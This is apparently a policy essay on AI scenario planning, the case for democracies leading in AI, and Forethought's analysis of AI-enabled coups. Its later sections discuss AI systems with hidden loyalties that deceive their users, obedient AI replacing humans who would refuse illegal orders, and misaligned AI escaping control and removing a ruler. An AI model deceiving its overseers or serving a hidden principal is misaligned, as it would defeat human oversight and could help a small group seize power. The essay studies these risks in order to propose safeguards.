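"Silicon Blackmail" holds regime type fixed if judged only by formal institutions, but not if judged by whether a majority of voters could still get a law passed. Both readings can be defended under the definition of regime type used here, which covers how rulers use power as well as how they gain and lose it. The first is supported by the fact that companies with important investments have always put pressure on governments. The second is supported by the scale of the pressure in the story, where even Congress and the EU give way to the same three companies.

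"Held fixed" seems the better code for "Arms Race", though this case is also open to dispute. The president runs a secret program, denies that it exists and hides it from Congress, which resembles executive aggrandizement. But democracies have run secret weapons programs before, including the original Manhattan Project, and remained democracies. Nothing in the story suggests that the president keeps the program secret for personal power or uses it against opponents. The program would, however, make a later abuse of power easier.

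The Canadian "Hyperpower" scenario, with a single ASI, is hard to code because it leaves its politics open. It says that a company, a government or an international organization might be in control, and that global tyranny could follow. It also describes as likely that whichever faction controls the first ASI will come to control both the government and the AI companies. The scenario would be undecided if coded by its events, but endogenous if coded by what its writers expect.

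According to its subtitle, RAND's "The AGI Coup" is about centralized development disempowering both the United States and its adversaries. Despite the title, that outcome fits a takeover by the AI itself better than a general or president using AI to seize a state. After a coup of that kind, someone would still be running the country. The scenario may be the set's only endogenous case, but even then it would be of little help in understanding how domestic institutions fail.

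Futures in which AI disempowers or kills everyone end every regime, so the table counts them as endogenous changes. A reader could reasonably exclude them, because they would teach a government nothing about backsliding. This choice changes the totals. The ten endings by Özcan and colleagues contain one regime change on the strictest reading, in "The Cognitive Revolution", and five on the broadest, which adds "Loss of Control", "Silicon Blackmail" and both endings of "Arms Race". On either reading, the set contains no exogenous change and does not vary regime type on purpose.

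### Why writers hold regimes fixed

The scenarios may hold regimes fixed because of who sponsored and hosted the work. Canadian officials would have had reason to be careful about publishing a scenario in which an American president overthrows the constitution, since the United States is their closest ally. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, however. When participants at the Ottawa workshop discussed an American ASI, some described internal power struggles that ranged from nationalization to a military coup. Some who discussed a less advanced future expected a general decline of democracy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota print these remarks in an appendix without names because the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. The main scenarios, which the writers had drafted as a background paper before the workshop, do not contain a military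 coup. RAND's study also holds regimes fixed, although no government client commissioned it and RAND paid for it out of gifts and its own income.

A wish to look non-partisan probably matters more widely. In a polarized country, any scenario about a lawless president will look like a comment on the current one, even if it is meant to apply to either party. Accusations of partisanship can be damaging, as the fate of the Strategic Futures Group suggests. Scenarios about invented rogue AIs and foreign rivals don't draw such accusations at home.

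Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may reflect a "focus on the technical elements of AI" at the expense of other factors because they interviewed mainly AI experts. Specialists in coups or constitutional law would probably have asked different questions.

The number of combinations is as much of a problem here as it was for the Centre for Future Generations. Adding one yes-or-no question about each country's regime would have increased Cass-Beggs and da Mota's 30 combinations to 120, far too many for a one-day workshop.

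The best statistical defense for assuming stable regimes is that the scenarios cover short periods. A yearly risk of regime change of 0.5 percent adds up to only 2.5 percent over five years, and a yearly risk of 1.5 percent to 7.3 percent. Writers who look ahead to 2030 can therefore argue that a stable regime is by far the most likely case. But these scenario sets don't exclude other unlikely events. Pavel and colleagues deliberately looked for improbable outcomes with large effects. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that it would be irresponsible for governments to ignore AGI or ASI even if its chance of arriving within five years were only 5 percent, because so much would be at stake. Regime change in a leading AI power is roughly as likely over the same period. Its consequences would be smaller than those of an uncontrollable superintelligence, but large enough that the same argument justifies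 at least one scenario about it.

The strongest argument for holding regimes fixed is that it makes scenarios easier to compare. RAND's readers can compare centralized with decentralized development because the countries' regimes stay the same. If the United States were a democracy in one scenario and an autocracy in the next, readers could not tell whether centralization or the change of regime had caused a difference in outcomes. Fixed regimes also suit foreign readers, since officials in Brussels or Ottawa cannot prevent a constitutional failure in the United States, and a scenario that depended on one might leave them with nothing to do.

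The last point is weaker than it looks, because allies would have many decisions to make. A Canadian government that relied on American tests of dangerous AI systems would have to decide what to do if an American president cancelled the tests and ignored a court order to resume them. It might want its own testers, or an agreement with other countries that did not depend on Washington.

Writers could also include regime change without giving up clear comparisons by writing one scenario twice with a single assumption changed. The state-run version of "Hypercompetition" would suit this well because only one sentence in it keeps the old balance of powers in place. In a second version, American courts would already have lost the power to constrain the executive when it took charge of the ASI, while China, the technology and the rivalry stayed the same. Any difference between the two outcomes,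 such as a higher risk of war or a weaker agreement on safety, would follow from the change of regime. This would add two pages to the set instead of 90 scenarios.

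## The assumption that democracies lead in AI

Most scenario writers assume that the American regime stays the same to keep their scenarios simple, but one influential policy argument depends on that assumption. Its supporters argue that the arrival of very powerful AI will go better if democracies build it first, because elected governments will use it with more restraint than autocracies and write better rules for everyone else. In practice, "democracies" mainly means the United States, where the leading companies are, and the rival is China. Supporters use the argument to defend military use of AI, limits on chip exports and even a national AI project. If the United States stopped being a democracy, the same policies would strengthen an undemocratic government.

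### Two versions from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for democracies leading in AI in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. His first argument in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* is military. He argues that superintelligent AI could do the work of a billion scientists and compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and suffered 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths. He thinks such a lead could even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them.

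Aschenbrenner cares whether a democracy leads in AI because he thinks superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Robotic soldiers and police would obey the dictator, so neither a coup nor a revolt could remove him. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know which values are right, and he trusts democracy because it lets people correct mistakes. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that the survival of both liberal democracy and the Chinese Communist Party was at stake.

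A lead also gives developers more time for safety. Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of it to check that they can still control the results, which a two-year lead would allow but a two-month lead would not. He considers an early treaty with China unrealistic because either side could gain too much by cheating. Once the United States is clearly winning, he thinks it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous systems. Under this deal, the Communist Party would keep its power at home.

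In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny key equipment to its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, its opponents would find it better to accept the same bargain than to compete.

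Amodei hopes that this strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. He expects better health and education to weaken support for authoritarian leaders, and he expects dissidents to organize using AI that censors cannot block. But he sees no strong reason to think that AI favors democracy by itself, and he acknowledges that democracies have often slid backward, some of them recently. Still, the strategy includes no plan for a coalition member that becomes less democratic.

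### Abuse by democracies and by AI companies

In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranks the actors most likely to use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that compete in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies.

Amodei ranks democracies second because they could turn their AI tools on their own citizens. American law makes this difficult. For example, the Fourth Amendment limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army in domestic policing. But AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around such safeguards, and Amodei adds that the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, which he doesn't name. He would still arm democracies, within limits, and compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also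 attack it.

Amodei proposes a complete ban on using AI for mass surveillance of a country's own people or for mass propaganda aimed at them. Existing law may not be enough, because the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution, and AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support a new civil liberties law or even a constitutional amendment to stop this. Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate defensive uses, so he wants close scrutiny of them, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

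Amodei includes AI companies on the list because they control data centers and the best models, and some could manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but he doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders, can control them. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. He also worries that heavy investment in AI ties the companies' interests to the government's and makes them reluctant to criticize it.

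These limits work only if someone can enforce them. A government that ignored its courts would probably also ignore a ban on surveillance, and Amodei doesn't say how far a democracy can decline before it should no longer be armed. The question is a practical one for his company, Anthropic. Critics cited by The Decoder, a technology news site, point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps American immigration authorities track migrants.

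### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the company's fullest statement of the argument. It came out on May 14, while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing "no coincidence". The paper's two futures are meant to show legislators the results of a choice they faced at the time.

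The forecast rests on computing power. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei is expected to produce 4 percent as much of it as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet the best American models are ahead by an estimated "at least several months", a small gap given the difference in chips. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies smuggling in banned chips or using them in data centers abroad, and to their training models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. By another estimate, stricter controls could give the United States about 11 times China's computing power. Anthropic concludes that stopping both practices might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it does not show how it converts computing power into months.

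In the first future, the United States closes the loopholes. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has nothing comparable to that year's new releases until 2029 or 2030. The world economy runs on American AI, more countries join the democratic coalition, and its members write rules that protect civil liberties. In the second future, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster, sells cheap systems around the world, and gains access to more critical infrastructure in other countries. American politics affects either future only through AI policy, meaning export controls, action against distillation, and support for adopting AI at home and selling it abroad. The Communist Party still governs China in both futures, which is a separate assumption.

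Anthropic describes competition on four fronts:

- intelligence, or who develops the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or who integrates AI best into business and government
- global distribution, or whose AI the world economy runs on
- resilience, or "which countries sustain political stability through the economic transition"

Anthropic considers intelligence the most important advantage. It expects resilience to be critical too, but says it "won't focus on it in this essay". Its recommendations are to tighten chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI, and none of them concerns political stability.

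Even a full treatment of resilience might have missed democratic backsliding, because stability and democracy are different. A country whose ruling party calmly took control of the courts and won every later election could rate as more resilient than a democracy that went through mass protests and a change of government.

### Three claims in one assumption

The statement that democracies lead in AI combines three claims:

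- The leading firms are in democracies.
- Those states stay democratic for as long as the lead matters.
- Elected institutions control what the firms build and how people use it.

All three have to be true for the lead to bring the promised benefits, but the four texts defend them very unevenly.

| Text | Leading firms are in democracies | Those states stay democratic | Elected institutions control the firms |
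|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Argued, on condition that the labs stop theft | Mostly assumed, from the long record of American institutions | Argued at length |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Argued as a goal for a coalition | Doubted in general, assumed for the coalition | Assumed, as close cooperation between firms and governments |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Argued, mainly through chip controls | Treated as a risk, with limits on use as the remedy | Partly argued, through scrutiny and company promises |
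| Anthropic, *2028* | Argued with figures | Assumed, with resilience set aside | Stated as a principle |

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for public control in *IV. The Project*, another chapter of his series. He predicts that the American government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he thinks it should. He argues that a private company with superintelligence could give its chief executive the power to overthrow the government. In his view, courts, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He believes the government is needed "regardless of the Administration".

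This defense conflicts with the chapter on the free world. One check he relies on is that generals can refuse an order, but he also expects robotic forces that never refuse one. The long record of American institutions comes from a period when rulers always needed human soldiers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also favors a national project, disagrees about those institutions, warning that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this". It recommends a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked.

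Anthropic writes that responsibility for the rules should rest with democratically elected governments, but it does not explain how they would control the companies. It gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities and was ready in April 2026. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access. Anthropic, a US company, released the model to selected partners, and the paper mentions no elected body that took part in the choice. The example supports the claim that the leading firm was in a democracy, but it doesn't show that democratic institutions were in control.

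If one claim holds, the failure of another can also be more harmful. If the government took firm control of the companies and the country then stopped being a democracy, its new rulers would inherit that control. Weaker government control would leave them less to inherit, but it could lead to a world like "Silicon Blackmail", in which elected governments survive but companies dictate terms to them.

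### Ding's objections and the replies to them

About two weeks after Anthropic's paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed seven of its assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. The seven do not include the assumption that the United States will stay a democracy, but several of his objections are relevant to it.

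One objection is that new technology spreads slowly. Anthropic claims that a regime could put new military capabilities into use "in weeks, not years". Ding's research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they took far longer. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. He also points to a small experiment at OpenAI in which AI wrote all the code for a product. The engineers had to reorganize their work around the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls look less attractive, because China would have time to build its own supply chain.

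Amodei had already answered part of this. He accepts that many social effects could arrive a few years after the technology, though he notes that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. He would refuse to sell chips to China even if powerful AI were much further off, because he believes China will build its own industry anyway. A reader commenting on Ding's post objects that Ding does not take seriously the chance that AI will speed up its own development. Ding mentions the possibility, but only one small experiment supports his answer to it.

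Both sides may be right about different uses. To become more productive, firms have to retrain staff and redesign millions of workplaces, whereas a security service that already collects messages mainly needs a model to read them. Repression could therefore spread faster than productivity. Slow diffusion would also make the American regime's stability matter more, because the country would have to stay democratic for longer. A yearly breakdown risk of 3 percent, the illustrative rate used earlier, compounds to 11.5 percent over four years and 26 percent over ten.

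Ding also rejects the choice between only two futures. He notes that companies already mix American and Chinese technology. For example, the American startup Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge argues that the focus on two superpowers hides the many countries building their own approaches to AI governance. Babic and Wong (2026) call "AI race" a misnomer because a race normally has a prize that the two sides cannot both enjoy. Anthropic uses the word "race" but warns that it can mislead because the competition has no finish line. If the competition has no end, it will keep mattering whether the leader is a democracy.

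In Anthropic's defense, it presents the futures as hypothetical, and comparing two that differ in one set of policies shows what those policies might do. The same method would work for regime type. Combining a large or small American lead with a democratic or undemocratic United States gives four futures, but Anthropic describes only the two in which the United States stays democratic.

His third objection is to technological determinism, the belief that a technology by itself determines what kind of politics follows. Ding thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that American officials made the same mistake in reverse when they expected the internet to spread democracy. Anthropic can reply that it has identified how AI could enable repression, since automated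 surveillance removes the need for human enforcers. Yoo and Mueller's doubts concern governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism, while Anthropic also worries about AI helping those that have. But if Ding's objection is right, it also implies that American systems will not by themselves keep their buyers, or the United States, democratic.

UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* also criticizes Amodei for determinism, arguing that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature instead of a choice that leaders like him make. Amodei does argue that nobody can stop the technology, because other companies or countries would build it. He thinks chip controls could slow autocracies by a few years at most, and that democracies could use this time to build AI more carefully.

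It is uncertain whether they would use their lead that way. Ding cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams know only their own progress, additional competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but reduce it at higher ones. A large lead therefore need not make AI safer. Tighter chip controls could also damage the cooperation with China that Anthropic says it wants. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the strategy works against American national security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

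### A lead without a democracy

A critic in the American magazine Current Affairs rejects a worldview in which "We (the Good Democracies) must stop Them (the Bad Autocracies)" and accuses Amodei of handing dangerous power to a military under an aggressive president. Aggression abroad does not by itself make a government undemocratic. But experts' scores for American democracy have fallen since 2025, so scenario writers have reason to consider what would happen if the decline continued while the United States kept its technical lead.

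Suppose that Anthropic's first future comes true except that, by 2028, the American executive no longer obeys the courts. The United States still has the chips, the companies and the military advantage over China, and for one to two years no other state has AI as capable as the systems under US jurisdiction. In Anthropic's scenario, this period gives democracies time to write rules, but an executive without judicial limits could use it to build the surveillance that Amodei wants to ban. Anthropic's observation that powerful AI could replace human enforcers applies to this government as much as to the Chinese Communist Party.

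Anthropic expects the lead to attract allies, who would then strengthen it. This cycle does not depend on the United States remaining a democracy, because countries that run their economies on American AI cannot easily stop using it. Every leading AI company in this future is American, so the other democracies would have none of their own. They would still have some leverage through the supply chain, which includes chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chip factories in Taiwan, but cutting off those supplies would also help China catch up.

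Aschenbrenner's plan has a similar weakness. He wants the United States to use its lead to impose safety rules on the rest of the world. If American democracy broke down, the government could still enforce those rules, but neither American voters nor other countries could hold it to them.

### The case for a lead by a flawed democracy

Defenders of a democratic lead can accept that American democracy might fail and still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, because China is already a closed autocracy. Even a weakened democracy may keep elections, independent groups and state governments that can resist and perhaps reverse the damage.

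A simple comparison shows how much risk this defense can bear. Let G be the benefit of a large lead over near-parity with China if the United States stays democratic, and H the harm of a large lead compared with near-parity if it does not. If p is the probability that it stays democratic, a lead is worth having when:

p × G > (1 − p) × H

With a breakdown risk of 11.5 percent over four years, the harm would have to be about 7.7 times the benefit to justify opposing the lead. If AI tripled the yearly risk halfway through, as in the earlier calculation, the four-year risk would be 22.1 percent and the threshold would fall to about 3.5. Someone who thought the harm was five times the benefit would support the lead at the lower risk and oppose it at the higher one.

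Aschenbrenner's warning about permanent dictatorship implies that H could be enormous, because the loss might never end. But H may be smaller for Americans because, as Amodei argues, rival powers with equally strong AI could each still repress their own people. Parity with China would therefore do little for citizens of an undemocratic United States. Most of the extra harm would fall on other countries, which would face a dominant autocracy with no rival to restrain it.

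The comparison also assumes that pursuing a lead does not change the risk of breakdown. If secret programs and automated forces give a president more power at home, p falls, and the race causes some of the harm. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher tries to avoid this harm without giving up the lead. He thinks that if the United States only regulated and slowed AI, China would win, but that automating the military and the executive without stronger checks could end Americans' freedom for good. He therefore wants institutions that would protect democracy even after voters elected a would-be tyrant. A US president can veto such laws, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses of Congress, so these laws would be easiest to pass under a president who had no wish to abuse the power they limit.

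## How AI could help a small group seize a state

Today, a president who wanted to rule without courts, or a general who wanted to remove the president, would need thousands of people to cooperate. Soldiers would have to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and enough people to stay at work to keep the country running. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. They define an AI-enabled coup as a small group, or even one person, using AI to seize illegitimate power over a state. This includes more than the coups Bermeo counted, such as a takeover by the head of an AI company, or executive aggrandizement if an elected leader carries it far enough with AI's help.

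### Why rulers need other people

Nobody can rule alone, because armies need soldiers, ministries need staff and the economy needs workers, and any of these people can refuse, delay or leak. Davidson told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* (2026) that soldiers are obliged to refuse an illegal order, and that officials who receive a doubtful one tend to question it and carry it out slowly. An AI system that its developers had trained for complete obedience would not refuse, question or delay such orders.

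AI could replace these people only if it were good enough at their work. Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. The researchers accept that this is far beyond the AI of 2025, but they think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They estimate that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system around the clock, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. Somebody would decide whom these copies obey. If they obeyed one person, that person would no longer face the refusals that have always limited rulers, even if the AI had no ambitions of its own.

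### Three risk factors

The most visible danger is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, meaning that it carries out that person's orders even when they break the law. Forethought expects leaders to ask for such systems for ordinary reasons, perhaps long before any of them considers a coup. In one of its hypothetical cases, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first. Better guidance is hard to write because the authorities disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis.

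An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the ministry that uses it while advancing the interests of someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to conceal an aim, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. The danger would be greater if AI later did most of the work of building new AI. Few people would then see how a system was made, and outside auditors with weaker tools might miss what a more advanced developer had hidden.

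Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Forethought expects fewer leading developers as costs rise, and fewer people with full access inside each one as AI replaces staff. Outsiders might not notice. Davidson pointed out in his interview with Gultasli that a company could make rapid progress by improving its software, without visibly building new data centers. He saw the fact that Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos widely as an early sign of restricted access.

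Each risk factor makes the others more likely. A president with sole access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and an executive whose AI staff answered only to them could more easily build hidden loyalties into AI systems.

### Three routes to power

In a military coup, the plotters take control of forces that the state already has. Once an army relies on autonomous weapons, plotters could take control of them through a commander's open authority, a hidden loyalty built into the weapons, or a cyberattack. They would not need the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop other troops from intervening.

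The plotters could instead build a force of their own. In another of Forethought's cases, a company automates its own workforce and then much of industry, and when the government tries to break it up, the chief executive switches the factories to making small armed drones. A head of state could also build up a personal guard through military purchasing. Show notes for an interview with Davidson on the podcast 80,000 Hours suggest, based on history, that perhaps 10,000 obedient military drones could be enough to seize power. The comparison is shaky, because small forces that won in the past usually did so when the rest of the army stood aside, which it might not do for a company.

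An elected leader could use the third route without soldiers, at least at first. Governments hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full. Cheap AI labor would let a leader enforce tax or licensing rules against every opponent, and replace officials in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. An AI adviser that nobody else could match might also help the leader win large majorities and find gaps in the constitution. Two slower changes could make this route easier. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens. A small group could also come to make the real decisions while elections continue, a possibility that 80,000 Hours explored with Hadshar in March 2026.

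Davidson considers this last route more plausible than a classic military coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he pointed to Hungary and Venezuela as democracies whose leaders had removed checks without AI. He was less sure how much a superior AI adviser would add. Experiments had found AI nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive people, but he expected AI to become skilled at long-range political planning later than at coding or mathematics, because it takes longer to learn whether a political plan worked.

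### The arithmetic of refusal

Replacing people with AI might greatly increase a plot's chance of getting the cooperation it needs. Suppose that the plot needs 100 units, such as battalions, police commands and ministries, to cooperate, and that each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If AI that never refuses replaces 80 of the units, only 20 can still refuse, and the chance rises to about 35.8 percent.

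The result depends heavily on how often people refuse and on how many of them the plot still needs.

| Human units that must all comply | Each refuses 5% of the time | Each refuses 20% of the time | Each refuses 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 20 | 35.8% | 1.2% | About one in a million |
| 5 | 77.4% | 32.8% | 3.1% |

In a country whose soldiers would mostly refuse, automating 80 percent of the units barely raises the plot's chance of success. Most of the increase comes when the last few human units are replaced. The model also assumes that a single refusal ruins the plot. If the plotters could tolerate ten refusals among the 100 human units, they would succeed 98.9 percent of the time at a refusal rate of 5 percent, and would hardly need AI.

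### Coups as coordination games

The weakest assumption is that units decide independently. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh used 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why some coups succeed and about half fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, soldiers can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and joining the wrong side is extremely dangerous, so most would rather be on the winning side than on the side they prefer.

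Coup plotters try to make people believe they have already won. Davidson told AXRP that they usually capture a radio station and make credible-sounding claims, or call the senior officers together, announce that everyone present has agreed, and rely on nobody objecting. Each officer then takes the others' silence as agreement. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh's theory owes much to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it.

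If each unit has a 5 percent chance of refusing to join a coup, but all units hear the same broadcast and react in the same way, there is a 95 percent chance that they all comply and a 5 percent chance that they all refuse. These odds are the same whether the plot needs 100 human units or 20, so replacing the other 80 with AI does not improve its chances. In an established democracy, however, everyone expects a coup to fail, so the 20 remaining units would refuse together, just as the 100 would have.

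AI could still matter by changing what officers expect other units to do. If 100 units decided independently, replacing 30 of them with obedient AI would raise the chance of full compliance only from 0.6 to 2.8 percent. But if officers join a coup once they see 30 units on the plotters' side, the same 30 could bring over the other 70. Davidson similarly claims that having 10 percent of AI forces loyal to the plotters could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis.

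The plotters might also use AI to change what the officers believe. In one of Forethought's cases, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a handful of officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. A radio broadcast can serve the same purpose, but listeners can doubt it more easily than an adviser they use every day.

Automating an army could also remove a protection that a regime gains by surviving coup attempts. According to the theory in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, officers who know that a regime has survived earlier attempts may never rebel, however unhappy they are, because none expects the others to. The past behavior of human soldiers is little guide to how newly bought machines would act, so for a time at least nobody could be sure what the rest of the army would do.

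Singh's evidence supports this reasoning without proving it. He found a strong correlation between success and the plotters' ability to project control, but plotters with more real support are probably also better at looking strong. His cases also involve human officers, who choose sides based on what they expect others to do. An AI system that obeys regardless of what others do would not make that choice, although the people around it still would.

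### Objections to the argument

Armies adopt new systems slowly, which protects against a military coup for as long as people do most of the fighting. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that an automated army would consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. A company that wanted secret control of all of them would face human reviewers, other contractors and a military already on the lookout for foreign spies, which he thinks might defeat the takeover. This would be less of an obstacle for a president, who could give orders openly. Forethought expects competition with rival powers to speed up automation, and a war scare could cut testing short. Slow adoption by the army also does little to stop an elected leader who relies on AI in ministries and election campaigns.

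Rival AI systems are another defense. If several companies have similar capabilities, their systems can check one another for hidden loyalties, and courts, opposition parties and journalists can get advice as good as the president's. Davidson thinks even two separate developers would provide much of this benefit. Rivals would help much less against AI that is openly loyal to a head of state, because an opposition party with excellent AI still could not install it in robots the government owns.

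Courts and companies might resist, as they have before. American law may not clearly forbid a robot army that answers only to the president, because lawmakers never imagined one. Davidson believes that such an army would violate the Constitution's intent, but he isn't confident that judges who read the text literally would forbid it. Companies can write limits into their contracts that a government can't change alone, but Davidson expects that a few AI companies would have little bargaining power against a determined executive. Resistance is therefore more likely to work before the government deploys the systems, while it still needs sellers and human staff.

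AI might also escape human control before anyone could use it for a coup. A president who knew that a system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend, would be foolish to put it in charge of an army. If the misalignment stayed hidden, however, the coup could succeed for a time, until the AI removed the new ruler.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, made a stronger version of this objection. He argued that an executive who built an AI with a hidden loyalty would have shown that AI can deceive its users, and should worry about being deceived too. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5 percent chance of that. Davidson replied that the company could have good tests that outsiders lacked, and that companies will probably deploy powerful AI widely despite such doubts. He conceded that fear of misalignment would make some plotters hesitate. Better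 methods for making AI do what its users want would remove that hesitation, and would not stop a leader from using an obedient AI to seize power.

### How likely Davidson thinks it is

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no figure. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He imagined about two uncertain steps, each with a 40 percent chance, which by themselves would give 16 percent. He also wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a company or a president could each provide a route to a coup.

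Davidson did not say what period his 10 percent guess covers. Spread over ten years, it is about 1 percent a year, and over twenty years about 0.5 percent. Both figures are close to the worldwide rate of adverse regime change in Goldstone and colleagues' data, so his guess implies that AI alone could expose the United States to roughly the risk that an average country used to face. In 2026 he also gave about a 50 percent chance that AI will start improving itself very rapidly within five years. That estimate covers when the dangerous capabilities could arrive and does not address whether anyone would use them to seize power.

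Singh's data limit how much AI could raise the risk of a successful coup by making attempts more likely to succeed. Where half of all attempts already succeed, AI can at most double the success rate, so any larger increase in risk has to come from more attempts. Established democracies have had very few attempts, and plotters there would probably have failed more often, so AI has more room to raise both the number of attempts and the success rate.

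### Safeguards

Forethought's proposals aim to restore some of the obstacles that the need for human cooperation used to create. Developers would train AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, and government contracts would require this. This is hardest when the law is unclear. If AI deferred completely to a court, the court could use the army to take power, but a clever lawyer might find a loophole if each system relied on its own reading. Davidson suggests that AI could predict how judges would rule if they acted in good faith. Filan worries that strict obedience to the law could make a state too rigid, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain.

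Refusal alone may not be enough either. By Davidson's own reasoning, machines that stopped working in a constitutional crisis could, like officers who stand aside, let a small loyal force win. Machines that fought for the constitution on their own judgment would pose a different danger. Forethought's more speculative idea avoids part of this dilemma by forbidding fully autonomous weapons to fire on citizens at home. Putting down an uprising would then require human soldiers, who could refuse.

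Control over military AI would also be divided. Each officer could command a small group of machines, or a large operation could require several people's approval and be subject to a court's veto. If five officers had to approve an unlawful order and each independently refused half the time, the order would go through 3.1 percent of the time, as the table shows. The protection would be weaker if the president could choose all five officers.

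Sharing access to powerful AI is meant to stop a single group from gaining a decisive advantage. Forethought proposes giving the public, or at least all major parties, access to AI for strategic advice, and giving hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. Employees and auditors would get tools for AI research so they could look for hidden loyalties in AI systems. Military tools should stay restricted, with several public bodies supervising them. Wider access makes misuse by terrorists or foreign states more likely, so how widely to share depends on the tool.

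Buying from several suppliers helps only if they are independent. If ten weapons makers all designed their products with one company's AI, the products would share its flaws and any hidden loyalty. Davidson imagines a robot run by one company's system that another company's system can switch off. A single national AI project like the one Aschenbrenner favors would make such independence impossible, and Forethought advises against such a project unless other dangers require it. Davidson says a carefully designed national project could be safer than the present situation, where few rules constrain the companies or the executive, but he would prefer several regulated companies to both.

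A leader bent on taking power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that removing some of them would require other people's consent, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if it were easy. The second point is plausible, but nobody has tested it on leaders with access to advanced AI.

### Turning the risk factors into branch points

Scenario writers can use the risk factors without guessing how likely a coup is. Each factor depends on decisions that governments and companies will probably make before anyone attempts a coup, and a scenario can branch at each decision.

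| Decision in the story | Branch with lower risk | Branch with higher risk | What the second branch makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
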